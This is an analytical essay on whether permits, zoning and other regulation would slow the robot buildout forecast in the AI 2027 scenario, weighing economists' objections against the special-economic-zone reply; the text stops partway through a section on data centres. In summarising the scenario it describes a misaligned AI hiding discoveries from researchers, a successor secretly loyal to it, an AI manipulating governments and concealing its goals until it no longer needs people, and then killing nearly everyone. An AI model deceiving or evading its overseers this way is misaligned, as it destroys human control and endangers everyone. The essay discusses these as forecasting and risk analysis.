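# Would regulation slow AI 2027's robot economy? The objection and the special economic zone reply

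## What AI 2027 predicts about robot factories, and what was said on the podcast

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of artificial intelligence, on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, turned the group's forecasts into a story. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, from 2025 into the 2030s. OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research and reaches superintelligence in December 2027. *AI 2027* defines superintelligence as an AI system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. About a year later, AI-directed factories are producing a million robots a month.

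A common objection to that last step is that regulation would slow it down. A new factory needs permits, zoning approval and often an environmental review, and opponents can sue, so one year could stretch into many. The authors reply that the United States and China, each afraid of losing to the other, would create special economic zones ("zones" from here on), where a government suspends or replaces some of the rules that apply in the rest of the country.

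AI 2027 has two endings, which diverge in the autumn of 2027. By then OpenBrain's researchers have found signs that their best system is misaligned, meaning that it has goals other than the ones they tried to give it, and a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. The committee votes to continue in the race ending, and to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. In the slowdown, the company at first keeps the system running under restrictions, then shuts it down after researchers catch it hiding discoveries from them, and rebuilds from an older design whose reasoning people can read. AI 2027 presents both endings as forecasts and recommends neither. The dates are tentative. A November 2025 note explains that 2027 was the forecasters' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence at the time of publication, and that their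 median estimates were somewhat later.

### How the race ending gets to a robot economy

A robot economy here means factories, mines, power plants and laboratories that robots under AI direction mainly run and expand. In AI 2027's race ending, the robot economy grows out of a military buildup. By mid-2028 OpenBrain's superintelligence, Agent-5, has become a trusted adviser in Washington. It persuades the US military that China is using its own AI to develop drones, missiles and the means for a nuclear first strike, and China's AI systems make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both governments then set up networks of zones for new factories and laboratories, where they waive red tape and an AI acts as central planner.

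The workforce is human at first. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high pay. Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, down to the details of factory construction, because its designs are generations ahead of anything the workers know. Some of the new capacity makes weapons and consumer goods, but most of it goes into building more capacity. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million new robots a month. Without outside trade, their economy would take about a year to double in size (its doubling time), but trade with the human economy makes it grow faster. AI 2027 predicts that this trade will speed up growth enormously early on, when the zones depend on outside shipments and can strip existing industry for equipment, and that the effect will fade as the robot economy outgrows what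 people can supply.

In an appendix, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain why they think a doubling time of a year is plausible. Converted factories make robots, the robots help to build better factories, and those factories make better robots, until the zones together are as large as the human economy and have to find their own raw materials and energy. They make a rough estimate of the speed of this loop by comparing a car factory's weight with the weight of the cars it makes in a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 750,000 vehicles a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons of cars. The plant has 4.5 million square feet of floor, while the Empire State Building has 2.77 million and weighs 365,000 tons. If the plant weighs as much per square foot as the Empire State Building, it weighs about 590,000 tons and makes roughly two and a half times its own weight in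 cars every year.

This is thin evidence about a whole economy. A car plant assembles steel, glass, chips and batteries made by other firms, and it produces cars rather than another car plant. AI 2027 acknowledges that the doubling time is hard to predict, and also gives reasons why a year might be too slow, such as populations of plants and insects that double in weeks. Overall, it predicts that economic growth will speed up by about one and a half orders of magnitude over a few years. Since the world economy now doubles roughly every twenty years, that implies a doubling in about seven or eight months, which fits a one-year doubling time shortened by trade.

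Later in the race ending, in 2029, the two countries agree to end their arms buildup and hand over control to a jointly designed AI, which is secretly loyal to its misaligned predecessors. By late 2029 robots and factories have overcrowded the existing zones, and governments open new ones all over the world. *AI 2027* presents this expansion as easy to win support for, because the early investors have become trillionaires. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. The AI then asks for land where people live, and gets permission without much trouble. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

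Ordinary rules survive outside the zones for most of this time. In late 2026, the Defense Department is slow to adopt OpenBrain's systems because of its bureaucracy and procurement process. In 2028, new medicines arrive every week and move through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, at unprecedented speed, which AI 2027 still calls "excruciatingly slow". AI 2027 predicts that regulation will persist even after superintelligence, except where governments lift it in particular places for a particular purpose. Its timetable for robots depends on those places being large enough and opening early enough.

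### Zones in the slowdown ending

The slowdown ending also has special economic zones, and they come sooner. Only AI research slows down in this ending, and only for a few months. In February 2028 the American president, advised by a nearly superintelligent system, chooses to race China for a decisive advantage. Both countries then announce zones for a robot buildup without the usual red tape. Superintelligence arrives two months after that, so the governments are acting in expectation of it. The zones are running by May.

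This version of the story is more explicit that, once the rules are gone, the buildup is limited by the physical work of buying and assembling equipment and of making and moving the machines. Kokotajlo and colleagues start from American car production of about a million vehicles a month and reason that converting a tenth of the car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. They then project a million a month by the middle of 2028, counting humanoid robots, self-driving vehicles and specialised factory equipment together. They explain this second step much less than the first. If each robot took the place of one car, a million a month would require every car factory in the country, although many robots are smaller than a car and a plant might make more of them. In a footnote, they concede that no assembly lines in history have been converted this fast, and their argument relies on superintelligences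 directing every worker and tracking every supplier at once.

Both endings contain zones, so the prediction does not depend on a misaligned AI manipulating its government. It may depend on an arms race with China, which is under way in both endings when the zones are created.

### The conversation with Patel

Dwarkesh Patel questioned Kokotajlo and Alexander about the scenario at length in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an episode of his interview podcast released for the launch. His doubts about the robot timetable concerned invention. People built steam engines before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics, he said, and deep learning had to wait for the computer-games industry to produce suitable chips. A million superintelligences asked to cure cancer in the 1960s might first have had to work through decades of progress in chipmaking. On this view, new technology comes from tinkering across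 a whole economy, which even brilliant minds in a data centre cannot skip.

Kokotajlo accepted much of the picture but disputed the speed. He said the AIs in the scenario do need practical experience, but there are about a million of them, they think at least fifty times faster than people, and they learn more from each experiment than the best human would. Alexander defended the figure of a million robots a month by pointing to the American car plants that switched to making bombers in the Second World War. The switch took about three years, and he thought superintelligence might do it in one.

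Kokotajlo then tried to quantify the disagreement. Setting aside nanotechnology and other exotic inventions, he asked Patel to suppose that there is an army of superintelligences in early 2028 and that the president, as in the scenario, is eager to deploy it to beat China. He asked how many years it would take for the robot economy to become self-sufficient, meaning that it could keep running and growing even if every human dropped dead. Patel said that he would need to sit down with the numbers, but guessed "maybe 2040 or something like that". Kokotajlo summed up the gap as ten years against one.

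Patel's guess of 2040 allows time for trial and error rather than for red tape. The question he was answering largely left out regulatory friction, meaning the time and cost added by permits, zoning, environmental review, litigation, licensing and safety approval. Someone who shares his doubts about invention and also expects heavy friction should probably name a later date, though perhaps not much later, since some of the paperwork could be done during the trial and error. Patel made the guess offhand in the middle of a conversation, so it is weak evidence.

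Kokotajlo asked specifically about self-sufficiency because a misaligned AI that needs people to maintain its computers would wreck itself by going to war with them. Once the robot economy can run without people, the AI can reveal its goals without that risk. He told Patel that the important parts of the story would not change if nanobots took another hundred years. A delay in self-sufficiency would matter more. If it came in 2040 instead of 2029, the AI would have a practical reason to keep people alive for another decade, and people would have ten more years to find out that something is wrong. This is true whatever causes the delay, so permits and zoning are relevant to the risk of catastrophe.

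Alexander brought up regulation. He said the team disagreed with the economist Tyler Cowen, who had described regulatory and other bottlenecks to deploying AI on an earlier episode. He argued that China would probably reach superintelligence at around the same time as the United States, and that officials in both countries would put it to work in the economy sooner because they would see that doing so would give them a lead. His account of the special economic zones differs slightly from the published one. On the podcast, the AIs ask for the zones, while in the passage on them in *AI 2027*, the governments create them without being asked. He also suggested putting the zones where few people live, such as a desert, and bussing workers in. The passage gives no location.

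In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post giving his own opinions and not necessarily the team's, Alexander acknowledged that zones cannot do everything. The first robots might have to be built by human workers in existing car factories, in an ordinary city such as Detroit. He thought zones on empty land were a good solution for the next stage, and that small zones covering a few city blocks might help with part of the first. This matters for the objection because the first stage has to finish within a year on AI 2027's timeline, and it takes place among neighbours, existing labour contracts and city ordinances.

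Patel did not pursue the point about regulation. His next question was about cultural evolution, and he never asked how the factories would get their permits. He did challenge a premise that the zones rely on, saying that politicians in Washington were not aware of the possibility of superintelligence and that a president who saw an impressive demonstration might just expect a somewhat better AI worker in a few years. Kokotajlo answered that the company would deliberately try to alarm the president, partly because a president on its side could get "a lot of red tape waived". Patel later argued against strict regulation, but he meant safety rules for AI laboratories. Near the end, while discussing jobs, Alexander returned to something closer to the objection. He found it quite believable that organised groups such as dockworkers and doctors would get politicians to protect their work long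 after machines could do it.

Alexander was also the less confident of the two guests about speed. He told Patel that he saw "only like 20% chance" of things going as fast as they do in the scenario, and that the timetable was Kokotajlo's estimate, not his own median. The 20% covers the pace of the whole story, from AI research to industry, and is not his probability that governments create zones. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he was sceptical of fast automation specifically, but admitted he had only vague heuristics to set against the other forecasters' work.

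Alexander's most important concession was that without an arms race, "the geniuses sit in their data center until somebody agrees to let them out". So for him, the objection about regulation is broadly right if no rival is close behind, and the dispute is over whether one will be. AI 2027's race ending complicates this slightly, because there the rivalry has to last only long enough to get the first zones open. The arms buildup stops in 2029, but the zones keep multiplying because by then they have made many people rich and the AI has captured the governments that might have closed them.

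## The objection: permits, zoning and other rules would slow the buildout

The objection from regulation has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A robot economy needs land, electricity, supply chains and official approvals.
2. People and institutions control all of these.
3. Those people and institutions act at human speed, however fast the applicant thinks.
4. Greater intelligence on the applicant's side does not remove their power to refuse.
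5. The robot economy therefore grows only as fast as its slowest step allows.

AI 2027 accepts much of this objection, since its zones depend on outside shipments at first and its new medicines still have to wait for FDA approval. A superintelligence might also file perfect applications or persuade officials, so refusals could become rarer without disappearing. The objection's conclusion is less certain than its premises, because a slow step slows the whole buildout only if nobody finds a way around it, and special economic zones are one proposed way to do that.

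### Cowen, Douthat and Dourado

Tyler Cowen makes the broadest version of the argument. In an interview that Patel released in January 2025, three months before AI 2027, he said that humans were the bottleneck. By his rough figures, government, healthcare, education and non-profit organisations make up about half of the American economy. He thought competitors would take perhaps thirty years to displace the organisations that use AI badly. A drug that now takes twenty years to develop might take ten, but it would still have to pass clinical trials and regulators. He also expected energy supply to lag, and public opposition to grow once people saw AI changing the world they had raised their children for. He pointed out that most of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to provide it is not scarce.

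Cowen (2025) put the argument in writing that February, in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the FDA's approval rate becomes the limit. He noted that many bottlenecks, such as employees who hate AI, have nothing to do with regulation. He estimated that AI will add half a percentage point to yearly growth, which he called "very much a guess". That would make the economy about 19% larger after 35 years than it would otherwise have been, whereas AI 2027's robot economy doubles in one year.

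Cowen was estimating growth for a whole country, with AI joining organisations that people run. He relied partly on the O-ring model, in which the worst performer can set the productivity of the whole team, and he expected humans to be the worst performers soon. But he made an exception for some specialised calculations in which the machine does not need to work with people. A zone of AI-directed robots is an attempt to extend that exception to factories. Cowen's estimate for American GDP and AI 2027's robot numbers could therefore both be right.

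The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat made a narrower argument when he interviewed Kokotajlo in May 2025 (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). He said he was most sceptical of the timeline, because he had written about issues like zoning in American politics. A superintelligence might know how to build a factory full of robots, but ordinary people would still control the land and the supply chains. He would bet on a gap of five to ten years between the best design for a robot plumber and large numbers of factories making them. Kokotajlo called this reasonable but expected governments to reduce the regulatory delays.

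Douthat said he was betting from past experience, not making a forecast. His five-to-ten-year delay also includes the ordinary difficulty of setting up supply chains, so regulation accounts for only part of it. He also concedes far more to AI 2027 than Cowen does, since a robot economy that starts seven years late could still double every year after that.

The oldest of the three arguments comes from *Heretical thoughts on AI*, which the economist Eli Dourado published in early 2023. He argued that rules and politics would limit what AI could do for housing, energy, transport and health. Land-use policy is the biggest driver of housing costs in major cities, and local politics decides it. New solar farms, nuclear plants, transmission lines and mines face years of delay, public opposition and lawsuits. In transport, the United States had banned supersonic flight over land for fifty years,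 and the Biden administration was opposing smaller crews on cargo trains. The cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, which he blamed mostly on dysfunction in the industry.

Dourado's evidence is that computers, the internet and smartphones all arrived without fixing any of this. Cowen's guess and Douthat's bet have no such historical support. However, those technologies could not do construction work, and no president thought that the country would lose a war if they spread slowly. Some of the four industries also matter more than others to a robot economy. It needs large amounts of power and metal, so delays to transmission lines and mines would affect it directly. It does not need clinical trials, and it needs housing only for the people who work alongside the robots.

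### The economics of the slowest sector

A simple calculation supports all three versions. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can do half of the work 100 times faster but cannot speed up the other half. The faster half now takes half a day and the slow half still takes 50 days, so the project takes 50.5 days, about half as long as before. Even an infinitely fast AI could only double the speed. If a share *s* of the work stays slow, the speed-up cannexceed 1/*s*. To do ten years of building in one, AI would have to leave less than a tenth of the work at its old speed.

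In The Gradient, Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023) makes the same point with an imaginary economy that produces think-pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing think-pieces a hundred times faster, the economy may only double in size, because think-pieces are a poor substitute for buildings. They add in a footnote that the exact number depends on how demand for the two products responds to prices and incomes.

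The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti give this idea a formal model. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat output as a combination of many tasks, all of them essential. With two tasks the formula is

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task done and σ measures how easily one can stand in for the other. They assume that σ is below one, which makes the tasks "weak links": with an infinite amount of the first task, output would still only equal the amount of the second. If σ is one half and the two tasks start out equal, a hundredfold increase in one of them raises output 1.98 times, as in the example above. If σ were close to one, the same increase would raise output almost tenfold, and if it were close to zero, output would hardly change. So a lot depends on σ. For a legally required permit it is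 probably close to zero, since no amount of steel makes up for a missing signature.

When Jones and Tonetti fit the model to American data and run it forward, growth accelerates slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. An early abstract appeared on Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, in the post *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). Cowen had told Patel, however, that he did not find an earlier growth model of Jones's very predictive.

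The weak links in this model are tasks done by human workers, whose productivity improves slowly. The model does not include permits or courts, so it supports the objection only by analogy. A planning hearing resembles a weak link that the law reserves for people, so better machines would not automate it unless the law changed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) comes closer to regulation because it locates the bottleneck in the cost of human verification, or checking what AI has done, and much of what building inspectors and safety regulators do is verification.

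Several people have replied that the model is too pessimistic. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that it spreads innovation evenly over all tasks, when there would be intense incentives to aim it at the bottlenecks. He also suggests adding digital workers to the model, which could relieve the shortage of human labour. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones does. These replies are good on labour but weaker on vetoes, because a planning board can still reject a factory when there are enough workers to build and run it.

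The most important reply for AI 2027 is that an economy that builds its own inputs may not need the slow sectors at all. If robot industry starts as 1% of the economy and doubles every year while everything else grows at 2%, it overtakes the rest in the seventh year, even if hospitals and universities never change. A reader answering Dourado on the forum LessWrong made a similar calculation for semiconductors. If that industry alone grew by 30% a year, it could become the main driver of faster growth by around 2040, or by around 2030 if it grew by 100% a year, even if all of Dourado's industries stayed stagnant.

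This works only if the fast-growing part can make everything it needs in order to grow, or buy it from people willing to sell. Robot factories can do without universities, but they need land, electricity and metal. If they have to wait for a power line, that wait limits their growth, as in the example of the 100-day project. When a product becomes very cheap, its share of spending can shrink even as its quantity soars, so a robot boom might look modest in the GDP figures that Cowen and Jones are forecasting. The number of robots, mines and power plants matters more than their share of GDP for judging when a misaligned AI could do without people.

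### "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute two weeks after AI 2027, is the best-known alternative to it. In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. They distinguish four stages: the invention of a method, the development of products built on it, adoption by users, and diffusion through society, which may require changes to firms, norms and laws. They expect diffusion to be slow wherever safety is at stake.

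Later in 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that they do not expect self-improving AI to change this. Many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They think many of these limits should lie outside it, so they want to preserve some of the friction. They cite air traffic control as an institution that resists improvement, since it still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious. They also find that AI tends to speed up steps that earlier technology had already made efficient, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the real bottlenecks in place.

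In a long response to Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, Alexander treated self-improvement as a crux. They answered that he was mostly talking past them, because they think external bottlenecks decide the matter. But in November 2025 the two published a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, that narrows the dispute. It defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both sides agree that AI will diffuse gradually before that point, and that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, things will not be normal at all.

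That agreement assumes deployment. It leaves open whether rules could keep a strong AGI that already exists from building factories, which is the situation in AI 2027 at the start of 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system could be built in a laboratory alone, because they think building one would require slow feedback from the real world. In May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, they again listed regulation among the "speed limits" between a new capability and its economic effects.

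### Which frictions a zone could remove

A special economic zone could remove most of the delays on its own land, including those from zoning approval, building permits and environmental review. This answers much of Douthat's worry about land, at least for factories on empty sites.

Waiving rules inside a special economic zone would only partly help with what the zone needs from elsewhere. Transmission lines cross other people's property, mines may be several states away, and ports and component makers remain under ordinary law. A government could extend the waivers to particular lines and mines, but each extension would bring in new landowners and opponents. The zone could also generate its own power, as companies building data centres have begun to do. The magazine Prospect reported in 2025 that Elon Musk's company xAI was running a data centre on methane-burning generators, which alarmed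 neighbours worried about their health. Prospect also reported a wait of five to seven years for a new gas turbine. Waivers would not shorten that wait, because the bottleneck is physical, though a government could move its own zones to the front of the queue.

Lawsuits, state and local vetoes, and approval requirements for products sold outside the zone would mostly remain. Opponents could challenge the zone itself in court, and AI would help them too. Ramani and Wang quote the journalist Callum Williams, who observed that someone opposing a planning application can use GPT-4 to write a 1,000-page objection in five minutes, and somebody then has to respond to it. The zone's AI could draft the response just as quickly, but if the law requires a human official or judge to read both, the extra paperwork may slow the process.

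Rules on sales matter because the zones' early growth relies on outside trade, and some of their robots would be self-driving vehicles. A zone in Nevada could build driverless trucks freely but would still need California's permission to run them in California. California opened its roads to such trucks in 2026. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* describes a tiered scheme in which companies must test with a human safety driver before they test without one. FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* describes a draft that required at least a million test miles in total before commercial use.

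A hundred trucks driving 300 miles a day would cover a million miles in about five weeks. A large robot fleet could meet a similar requirement quickly, though officials would still need time to review the results. Companies could also start in another state, since Texas and Arizona had rules for driverless trucks before California did. A refusal by one state is therefore a smaller obstacle than a refusal by a national regulator such as the FDA.

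Regulators can also withdraw permission once the machines are working. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas, from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get past a Highway Patrol traffic break. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. The DMV called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and will keep the ban in place until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that, according to Waymo, the construction-site incidents caused no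 collisions or injuries.

The DMV changed the terms of a permit within days of the incidents, without a new law or a court case. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its markets outside California, where the order did not apply, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Rodriguez (2026), in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, reports that new state rules also let local officials keep driverless cars out of certain areas during emergencies.

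The case is only moderate evidence for the objection. Waymo's cars kept repeating a fault, whereas a superintelligent driver might never give the DMV a reason to act. The ban also applies to public freeways, where road crews were at risk, so it is weak evidence about a fenced site in a desert. Still, robots carrying goods between a zone and its suppliers would have to use public roads, where a state agency could stop them after a single week of failures.

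## The reply: would governments racing each other waive the rules?

When Douthat objected that people would still control the land and the supply chains, Kokotajlo asked him to imagine being the president. In this scenario, the superintelligences present detailed forecasts showing that they can transform the economy in one year if the government does what they ask, but that regulations will stretch the work to ten years if it does nothing. Meanwhile, China is going ahead. Kokotajlo said a president would be very sympathetic to that argument.

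Such a president would open a special economic zone only if five premises hold. Leaders must see what is at stake, believe that the rival will put its own superintelligence to work, and prefer waiving rules to making a deal. They must also have the legal power to waive the rules, and opponents must fail to stop them. If each premise were 80% likely and independent of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time. They are probably not independent, since a president who thinks the country's survival is at stake will push harder against both the law and the opposition.

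### Would leaders see what is at stake?

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, Kokotajlo said that leaders who had not yet understood the danger of falling behind would learn it from the superintelligences. Alexander argued in his Astral Codex Ten post on the scenario that persuasion is a skill people learn, so an AI better than people at every such skill should usually get what it wants from politicians.

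A president might reasonably distrust this advice, because the company selling the AI would profit from the zones and a misaligned AI would also recommend them, as it does in AI 2027's race ending. But politicians know more about the subject than they did when Patel called them unaware. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a later interview with Kokotajlo, say Vice President Vance has read AI 2027. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo also testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. We can't infer from this whether a president would believe a forecast of one year against ten.

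Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that investors who had already made a fortune from superintelligence would be eager to pay for robots even without a Chinese threat. This profit motive is a good reason to expect demand for robot factories but a weaker reason to expect waivers, because profitable industries already lobby against permit requirements and mostly still have to get permits.

The interviewer then asked how much lobbyists and regulations would slow things down. "Enormously," he said, which was why the buildup took a whole year in the scenario. His estimate starts from industrial conversion in the Second World War and assumes that superintelligences could manage the work about five times faster. He considers regulatory friction already included, since wartime builders also had to overcome bottlenecks. This is only partly right, because the main American law on environmental review dates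 from 1970 and wartime builders didn't have to comply with it. The comparison also assumes wartime political will, which a business opportunity alone would probably not create.

### What a year's delay would cost

Alexander wrote that delaying for more than a year or so is "slow-motion national suicide" if China is also close to superintelligence and full automation means growth of 50% a year while half-hearted automation means 25%.

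The arithmetic doesn't support such a short deadline. If two economies start out equal, the ratio between them after *n* years is

(1.50 / 1.25)ⁿ = 1.2ⁿ.

The faster economy is 1.2 times as large as the slower one after one year, 1.44 times after two, about 2.1 times after four and about six times after ten. In 2025 the American economy was more than one and a half times the size of China's at market exchange rates, while China's was about a third larger after adjusting for prices. The difference between these two measures is larger than the one-year gap of 1.2. If the slower country lifted its rules after one year and also grew at 50%, its economy would stay about 17% smaller than its rival's.

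Alexander's figures therefore make a strong case against a ten-year delay but a fairly weak one against a one-year delay. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he uses different growth rates, 150% and 100%, over a more suitable period of ten years, after which the faster-growing country is nine times as large. AI 2027's timetable needs a stronger argument, because its zones have to open within months.

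But GDP may be the wrong measure. Kokotajlo asked Douthat to compare a country that keeps its superintelligences locked up with one that lets them build factories and design weapons. After a year or so, he thought, the second country would have complete technological dominance and might even be able to shoot down the other's nuclear missiles. If so, a year matters a great deal. However, a country could keep its planning laws without locking up its superintelligences, which could still design weapons, defend computer networks and run existing arms plants. The military argument for waiving rules is strongest for defence production, which might need far less land than a whole robot economy.

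The gap also opens only if the rival goes ahead with its own zones. Both governments might wait and watch each other, since large factories are hard to hide from satellites. In an August 2026 podcast interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo estimated that American AI companies led Chinese ones by about six months. At Alexander's original growth rates, a president who waited six months to see whether Chinese zones appeared would leave the American economy about 10% smaller relative to China's. That loss looks tolerable, but it would be much less so if the robot economy doubled every few weeks, or if the president thought that the first country to build new weapons would use them immediately.

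### A deal instead of a race

While researching AI 2027, Kokotajlo's team ran many war games. About ten people took roles such as the American president, the Chinese Communist Party, the heads of AI companies, the public and the AIs themselves, and played out a scenario turn by turn. He told 80,000 Hours that there was strong demand for some sort of deal "probably in a majority" of these games. Players worried about misalignment and unemployment, and both governments feared the other would race ahead to build weapons and robots. The main obstacle was distrust, since either side could sign an agreement and then run self-improving AI in a secret data centre.

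Kokotajlo was recalling an impression rather than a count, and players in a game do not face voters or generals. Still, this is some evidence against the reply, and it comes from the people who make the reply. The fear that is supposed to lead governments to create zones also led to a demand for restraint. Which one it leads to may depend on whether each government can check what the other is doing.

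The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is an attempt to solve that problem. Larsen, Kokotajlo and four colleagues published it in July 2026 as a second scenario, which recommends a course of action they call Plan A. Under this plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, open their AI research to each other's inspection, and delay superintelligence until 2040. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Alexander's post explains how the deal could work without trust. Inspectors would trace about 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both countries can audit. He thinks China might accept an enforced tie because it is behind.

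Plan A also has special economic zones, but for almost the opposite purpose. Alexander writes that uneven growth could restart the arms race and that unmonitored industry could make biological weapons, so the countries confine AI-assisted growth to zones they all monitor. They also cap the production of robots and computing power at four times the previous year's level. In the scenario's 2032, the United States is allowed 80 million robots, and companies pay around $200,000 for each permit.

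Rodriguez and Cox still describe extremely fast growth, with a limit of one doubling of the economy a year and American growth reaching about 85% by 2032–33. AI 2027 predicts the same doubling rate for its unregulated zones before counting outside trade. So the same forecasters think that an economy full of robot permits could grow about as fast as one without them, once it gets going. The speed of a buildout depends more on the kind of rules than on their number, because a company can buy a tradable permit in an afternoon, whereas a planning dispute can last for years.

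The team has little confidence in the economic details. It calls its economic model "relatively scrappy" in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* and notes that its members are not economists. It also has no good definition of the robot cap. Regulators can compare chips by calculations per second, but there is no natural way to decide how many humanoid robots a mining machine should count as.

*AI 2040* states that Plan A is mainly a recommendation, not a prediction. Rodriguez and Cox report that the *AI 2040* team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Hamamoto cites a supplement comparing possible plans, which gives Plan A slightly lower odds, 3–15%, and gives a race at nearly full speed 25–50%. In most of the other plans compared, the United States slows down a little or sabotages China's AI programme. The team therefore still expects rivalry, which supports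 the reply, but a government could race on AI research without waiving any factory permits.

Kokotajlo also told Lawfare that he regretted writing a scenario in which nothing important happens until there is a deal with China. He now thinks that serious domestic regulation of AI would probably come first, because many Americans want it whatever China does. A thousand employees of AI companies had recently signed a petition for the government to be able to slow AI development, and he said that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it. Someone could support such rules on AI research and still favour quick permits for factories. But the demand for these rules is evidence against the idea that fear of China will override other concerns.

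### What a president can waive

An American president could do part of this alone. The federal government owns about 28% of the country's land, including about 80% of Nevada, and a president can tell agencies to lease some of it for factories under existing statutes. State and local zoning has little force against the federal government's own projects there, but private companies on federal land have less protection from state and local rules. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed California to require a permit from a company mining in a national forest.

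Several environmental laws let a president exempt particular facilities on national security grounds, usually for a year or two at a time. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government move defence orders to the front of a supplier's queue and direct scarce materials to them, though Congress has to renew most of the act every few years. The act could help a zone get turbines or machine tools, but it would not suspend zoning or environmental review.

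A national emergency does not remove these limits. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that he needed authority from Congress. AI 2027 expects companies to convert car factories first, and these are on private land, where a president also has no general power to cancel state labour, zoning or environmental law.

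Congress could go much further. The REAL ID Act of 2005 let the Secretary of Homeland Security waive "all legal requirements" that would delay building barriers at the border, and it allowed court challenges only on constitutional grounds. A similar clause for robot factories would create something close to the zones in AI 2027, though landowners would still be entitled to compensation and opponents could still argue in court that the law was unconstitutional. Congress can also act fast when it is frightened enough. It passed the First War Powers Act eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, but a forecast from an AI may not have the same effect as an attack.

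China's leaders face fewer obstacles. In 2013, the national legislature authorised the government to suspend parts of the laws on foreign investment for three years in a new free trade zone in Shanghai. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that China can direct companies, allocate land and power, and mobilise industry, while the United States is much less able to direct companies and physical infrastructure quickly. If that is right, a race would give an American president more reason than China's leaders to waive rules, because China could build faster, but the president would be less able to waive them.

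### What real zones have done

Most existing zones waive much less than the ones in AI 2027. UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, describes zones that offer tax breaks, relief from customs duties, simpler permits and sometimes different employment rules. Zones can also add rules. In Shenzhen, China's best-known zone, the Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* promote AI companies but also provide for ethical guidelines against discrimination and invasions of privacy.

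Two studies estimate the effects of China's zones. Jin Wang's *The Economic Impact of Special Economic Zones* (2013) uses about three decades of data to compare cities that received zones earlier with cities that received them later. It finds that zones raised foreign investment per person by roughly a fifth without driving out domestic investment. Yi Lu, Jin Wang and Lianming Zhu's *Place-Based Policies, Creation, and Agglomeration Economies* (2019) examines zones that opened between the economic censuses of 2004 and 2008. It finds that investment, employment, output and wages rose in the designated areas, more through new firms than through growth in existing ones. The effects were larger in industries that rely heavily on machinery.

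These gains are real, and some came within four years, but they are far smaller than the growth AI 2027 predicts for its zones. The studies cannot show how fast a zone with superintelligent managers would grow, but they suggest that waivers and tax breaks alone produce moderate growth, so most of the speed in AI 2027 would have to come from the AI.

### Data centres as a partial test

Governments have already started to waive rules for AI, though mainly for data centres. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to speed up federal permits for large data centres, shorten their environmental reviews and open federal land to them. The next day, the Department of Energy picked four of its own sites for data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory. In May, the Supreme Court had told judges to defer more to federal agencies on the scope of environmental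 reviews.

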